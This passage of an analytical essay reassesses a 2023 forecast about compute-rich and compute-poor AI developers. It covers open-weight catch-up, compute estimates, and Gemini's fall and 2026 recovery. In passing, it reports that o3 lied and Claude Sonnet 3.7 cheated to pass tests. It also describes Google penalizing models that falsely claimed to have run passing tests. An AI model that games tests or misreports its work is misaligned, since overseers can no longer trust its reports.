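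Mixtral is the better counterexample, since Mistral was only eight months old when it released the model and had no access to a hedge fund's chips. It is also a more modest result, because Mistral came close to GPT-4 only after OpenAI had released a newer model.

Followers also benefit from the leaders' earlier spending. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included "a significant number" of responses from OpenAI's models, but said it had collected them accidentally along with text from the web.

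### Two theories of catching up

Researchers disagree about whether falling costs let small developers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, think the largest developers usually stay ahead. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns money into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. A given performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same money also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender therefore reaches each new capability first and has usually moved on by the time others get there. When V3 came out, OpenAI had just announced o3, a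 far stronger reasoning model.

This argument depends on better performance remaining valuable. When a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, the leaders stop improving once they reach it and the rest catch up. The simplest version of the argument also assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train. In practice, the leaders spend more each year and keep methods secret, which widens the gap. The last assumption also fails, because open-weight releases let developers with less compute download models they could never have trained.

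Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect diminishing returns to close most of the gap. They start from a published scaling law for the loss of a well-trained model:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, and the loss can't fall below 1.7 however much is used. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. Cheaper hardware and better methods multiply the meek developer's effective compute by 3.9 each year, while the leader's grows 14-fold. At these rates, the part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks by 19% a year for the meek developer and 34% for the leader. The gap between them widens for a little over three years, to about 24% of the removable loss they started with, then falls to 10% by year ten and about 1% by year twenty.

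So the theory doesn't rebut the post for 2023 to 2026. Under the theory, a developer that could afford a frontier model in August 2023 and never raised its budget would be furthest behind around the end of 2026. In the real-world data that Gundlach and colleagues examined, the gap closed quickly among models at a fixed price to run, but seemed to hold steady or widen among models of a fixed size.

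Their core assumption is that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They acknowledge that this may not hold with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and R1 and its successors rely on both. It may also not hold under competition, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

In their group's follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score. On measures without a maximum, it closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (under mild conditions, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). Suppose a coding model makes an error on a small share of steps. Halving that share barely changes its success rate on short tasks, which was already close to 100%, but doubles the length of task it can finish at a given success rate. By their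 estimate, halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. A customer with very long tasks might pay for that improvement, but one with short tasks has little reason to.

This supports Lambert and Rickard's 2023 argument that companies without frontier models could still serve many customers well, and Patel and Nishball's view that the companies with the most compute would build the frontier models.

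### The gap in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), are among the groups that have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Many of the results concern GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and its successor GLM-5.3.

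| Source | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | about 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
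| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best work. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

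Still, developers who trail by four to ten months have not fallen far behind, and the difference in compute is much larger than the difference in ability. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, level with Grok 4, which xAI had trained with roughly 86 times as much compute and released six months earlier.

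According to TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (April 2026), American start-ups are quietly building on Chinese open models, and the largest cloud companies offer them like any other product. The article rated DeepSeek's new V4, which runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, in the same class as the eight-month-old GPT-5 at a fraction of the cost.

### The companies on the poor list

Other companies gave away the kind of models that the post thought Hugging Face and Together would lack, so the two did not need to train their own. Together now sells access to several of these models, and Epoch ran some of its tests of GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking through Together's service. Hugging Face remains a central site for sharing models and also uses them itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend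 itself during a security breach in 2026. Neither company trains frontier models, so the post was right about their research, but it was wrong about the consequences.

Databricks took something like the post's advice. In March 2024 it released DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 12 trillion tokens, but stronger open models soon overtook it. The company still prospered, and in December 2025 it announced new funding at a valuation of $134 billion. Databricks is mainly a data business, so its valuation is weak evidence about its AI models, but it does show that a company on the list could do very well without a leading model.

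Mistral was not named on the list, but it was the kind of European start-up that the post dismissed. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. "Completely uncompetitive" was plainly too strong a description of such a company. The forecast that Europe would fall behind has been more accurate, since the open-weight models that led the 2026 comparisons by Epoch, CAISI and AISI were all Chinese.

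## Google's compute lead and Gemini's standing, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Patel and Nishball called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world, and later estimates support the claim. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

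Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, so a TPUv7, one of Google's newest TPUs, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch warns that this ignores differences in memory and software. It also ignores cost, where Google seems to have a further advantage. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated in *TPUv7* that the chip costs Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 and has a peak speed only about 10% lower, which makes each operation nearly 40% cheaper. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own cost model, but Anthropic evidently found the chips attractive too, since it agreed to take a million of them.

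### How much compute the laboratories use

Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business. Some of that half runs Gemini for business customers, but much of it goes to other companies. DeepMind shares the other half with the rest of Google, which uses it for recommender systems, among other things. Epoch's best guess was that DeepMind used slightly under half of the total.

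In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five laboratories at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and running models for users.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
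| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the laboratories' chips from figures such as power capacity and spending, because the laboratories rarely disclose them. It assigns a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, draws many samples and reports the median. The range for DeepMind is the widest because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less, but the median estimate for DeepMind is only about a third of the compute Google owned.

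OpenAI's growth explains much of this. Patel and Nishball's 2023 chart showed OpenAI's stock of GPUs quadrupling in two years. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Faster chips account for part of that growth, but the power capacity of its data centres also grew more than ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. The post was right about Google's position but badly underestimated how fast a competitor could grow by renting computing power.

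### Gemini's rise and fall, 2025 to August 2026

Google's best model in spring 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *AI #114*, Mowshowitz rated it more trustworthy than its main competitors, because OpenAI's o3 lied and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated to pass tests. He still found that o3 was more often the more useful model, and he blamed Google's marketing for Gemini's lack of popularity.

Google took the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which it had trained entirely on TPUs. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, wrote that Google was back at the top of the leaderboards, but he expected another model to overtake it within a month or two. SemiAnalysis called Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely released frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. Altman declared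 a "code red" at OpenAI. This was the closest events had come to the 2023 forecast, though almost two years late.

Artificial Analysis often replaces the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index with harder ones, so only the rankings are comparable across versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 57 in early 2026 but 30 on the version in use that September. On version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro came third with 48 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 51 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 49, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Gemini 3.1 Pro then took first place, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and at less than half the cost, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It did less well on some tests of agentic work (long tasks a model does by itself) and in rankings based on users' preferences,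 according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

Competition then moved to agentic work, and for more than seven months Google released nothing above its smaller, cheaper Flash class. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May. Latent Space's summary of reactions includes complaints that it cost more than earlier Flash models and that GPT-5.5 on a medium setting might be smarter, cheaper and faster. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other laboratory's best model. Pichai had promised Google's next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for that month. It missed three release deadlines, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), and never came out.

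Google was also losing senior researchers. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and whose memo gave the 2023 post its title, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Other employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April deal that let the US military use Google's technology, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported.

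On 5 August Google replaced Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as head of the lab. He gave up daily management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other leading engineers to found the company Discovery Loop. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, compute and distribution to compete, and Hassabis praised the progress on the unreleased Gemini 4.

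### SemiAnalysis gives up on Gemini

Two days later, SemiAnalysis published a forecast about Google that was almost the opposite of its 2023 forecast. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". (GCP is Google's cloud business, and Patel was a co-author.) They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and judged its latest release, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generally worse than models from Meta and SpaceXAI and the best Chinese open-weight models. They also quoted their July note to clients, in which they had predicted that Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both pass Gemini by the end of 2026.

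Kan and colleagues still considered compute the lifeblood of AI progress, but they complained that Google was selling it. They estimated that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented. Meta and SpaceX also rented out spare capacity, but they could take it back for their own researchers, while Google could not because it had signed long contracts. When asked why he sold chips to a competitor of Gemini, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had said that this followed naturally from Google being a "platform company".

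Google might choose this for the revenue. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualized revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They expected Google Cloud to earn over $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, and another $120 billion from selling TPUs. They concluded that Google had put short-term profit ahead of its position at the frontier.

They also considered the argument that, because the old leadership was clearly failing, a new team with a blank slate might have better odds, perhaps strengthened by buying a start-up. They rejected it because they blamed Google's slow, bureaucratic and timid culture more than any individual. They wrote that DeepMind had built a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google had blocked its release for fear of disrupting Google's main business.

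Others read the same events differently. Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, agreed that Google might never lead again and put it six months behind in coding. But he thought this probably didn't matter, because customers care whether a product works and what it costs. The newsletter 94040 argued in *Google* that losing the top researchers was probably necessary and would help Gemini.

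### Gemini 4

The second forecast failed much faster than the first. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index at 53 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three laboratories again. At first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use the model. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

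Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, less than three months after SemiAnalysis had put the odds at zero. It scored 59 on version 5 of the index and had the top score on four of the nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Martindale, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Google again limited early access to selected cyber defenders, on terms given in Levytam's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (2026). Carbon did not lead in coding or office work. On one test of long office tasks, it was behind Meta's Muse Wonder, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

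Gao (2026), in *榜单第一，市值暴跌！*, reported that Carbon's hallucination rate (how often it made things up) had risen. Carbon still led the index's test of factual knowledge, which penalizes guessing. Both results are possible if Carbon answered more questions correctly but guessed more often on the rest.

Google's lead lasted three weeks at most. By 18 November, its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored one point higher than Carbon and took about 21 minutes per task instead of 36. On a separate index of coding agents, it scored 59 to Fable 5.2's 58, at less than half the cost per task. Coding had been Google's weak point, so this result may matter more than Carbon's brief first place.

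SemiAnalysis admitted its mistake. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO (2026), in *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (roughly, "To apologize to Gemini, please queue"), reported that Patel had apologized personally after Carbon's results. On 20 November the firm posted a joke apology form addressed to Hassabis. The excuses it ticked included not reading the model card and listening to a roommate who worked at Anthropic. It also crossed out "is" in its August headline, "Gemini is cooked", to make it "Gemini cooked". Hassabis accepted the apology.

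The July forecast about Meta and SpaceXAI was also proving wrong. Both had models ahead of Carbon on the office test, but neither was ahead of Google in the overall ranking of 18 November.

Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher, said that some of the problems SemiAnalysis described were real and that his colleagues had printed the article and kept it on their desks as a reminder. APPSO also reported that a shortage of compute and disagreements among project leaders had left coding short of resources. But it was a mistake to judge Google's future by the models it had already released. On 22 July, two weeks before the leadership change, Pichai had told investors that Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4, and was concentrating a large amount of compute on it. The reorganization therefore cannot explain most of the recovery, and DeepMind had more access to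 Google's compute than Kan and colleagues believed.

Google also changed the model's post-training. Melvin Johnson, who led that work, described the method at a conference on 12 November, in a talk that opened with SemiAnalysis's article. About 100,000 Google employees use the company's coding tool each day. His team let them try candidate models blind on their real work and turned the models' failures into new training tasks. The team also removed tasks that a model solved on every attempt because, as in R1's training, a model learns nothing from answers that all score the same.

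The team also checked the model's reports of its work against a log of what it had done. An accurate report of a half-finished task could earn part of the reward, but the team heavily penalized reports of passing tests that the model had never run. Johnson said an earlier baseline model made false claims 8% of the time on a difficult internal test, compared with about 1.5% for Carbon. These are Google's own figures, but they are consistent with the improvement in coding that Artificial Analysis measured.

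DeepTech (2026) reported in *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* that Kavukcuoglu credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. In July, SemiAnalysis had written that Google lacked the conviction to pursue this approach.

### The other GPU-rich firms

The other companies that the 2023 post called rich fared very differently. Inflection had one of the largest H100 orders of any start-up. In March 2024, seven months after the post, Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models. Readers could not tell from its place on the list whether it could find enough customers to pay for its chips.

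Meta had far more computing power than Inflection and a profitable business to pay for it. At the end of 2025 it owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that spring. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute for the systems that choose posts and ads. Late that year it shifted sharply towards frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers very large pay packages and promised his new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Muse Wonder's result against Carbon suggests that the change helped, though Meta still ranked outside the top three overall.

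xAI had also learned that chips alone were not enough. In 2026, after its record training run for Grok 3, it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, and Anthropic was to pay up to $15 billion a year.

Anthropic's success is the hardest to reconcile with the post's emphasis on owning chips, because the company owns very little of its hardware. Its cloud bill in both 2024 and 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet in June 2026 its best model led every other laboratory's by nearly five points. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs outside customers up to 30% less per hour than a GB200. Google's efficient hardware thus helped one of Gemini's strongest competitors. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion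 in the first three months of 2026, which paid for more computing power.

Anthropic is still not GPU-poor. Every laboratory in Epoch's table used at least half a million H100-equivalents, so staying near the top still seems to require an enormous amount of compute. But among laboratories with that much, the amount of compute does not reliably predict which one leads.

Patel and Nishball had also argued that researchers would go where the chips were. Shazeer and Jumper left Google, which owned the most, but joined laboratories with plenty of compute, so the argument was partly right. However, Patel and Nishball had assumed that researchers could get chips only from an employer. Dean's new company will get its compute from Google, and Alphabet is a founding investor.
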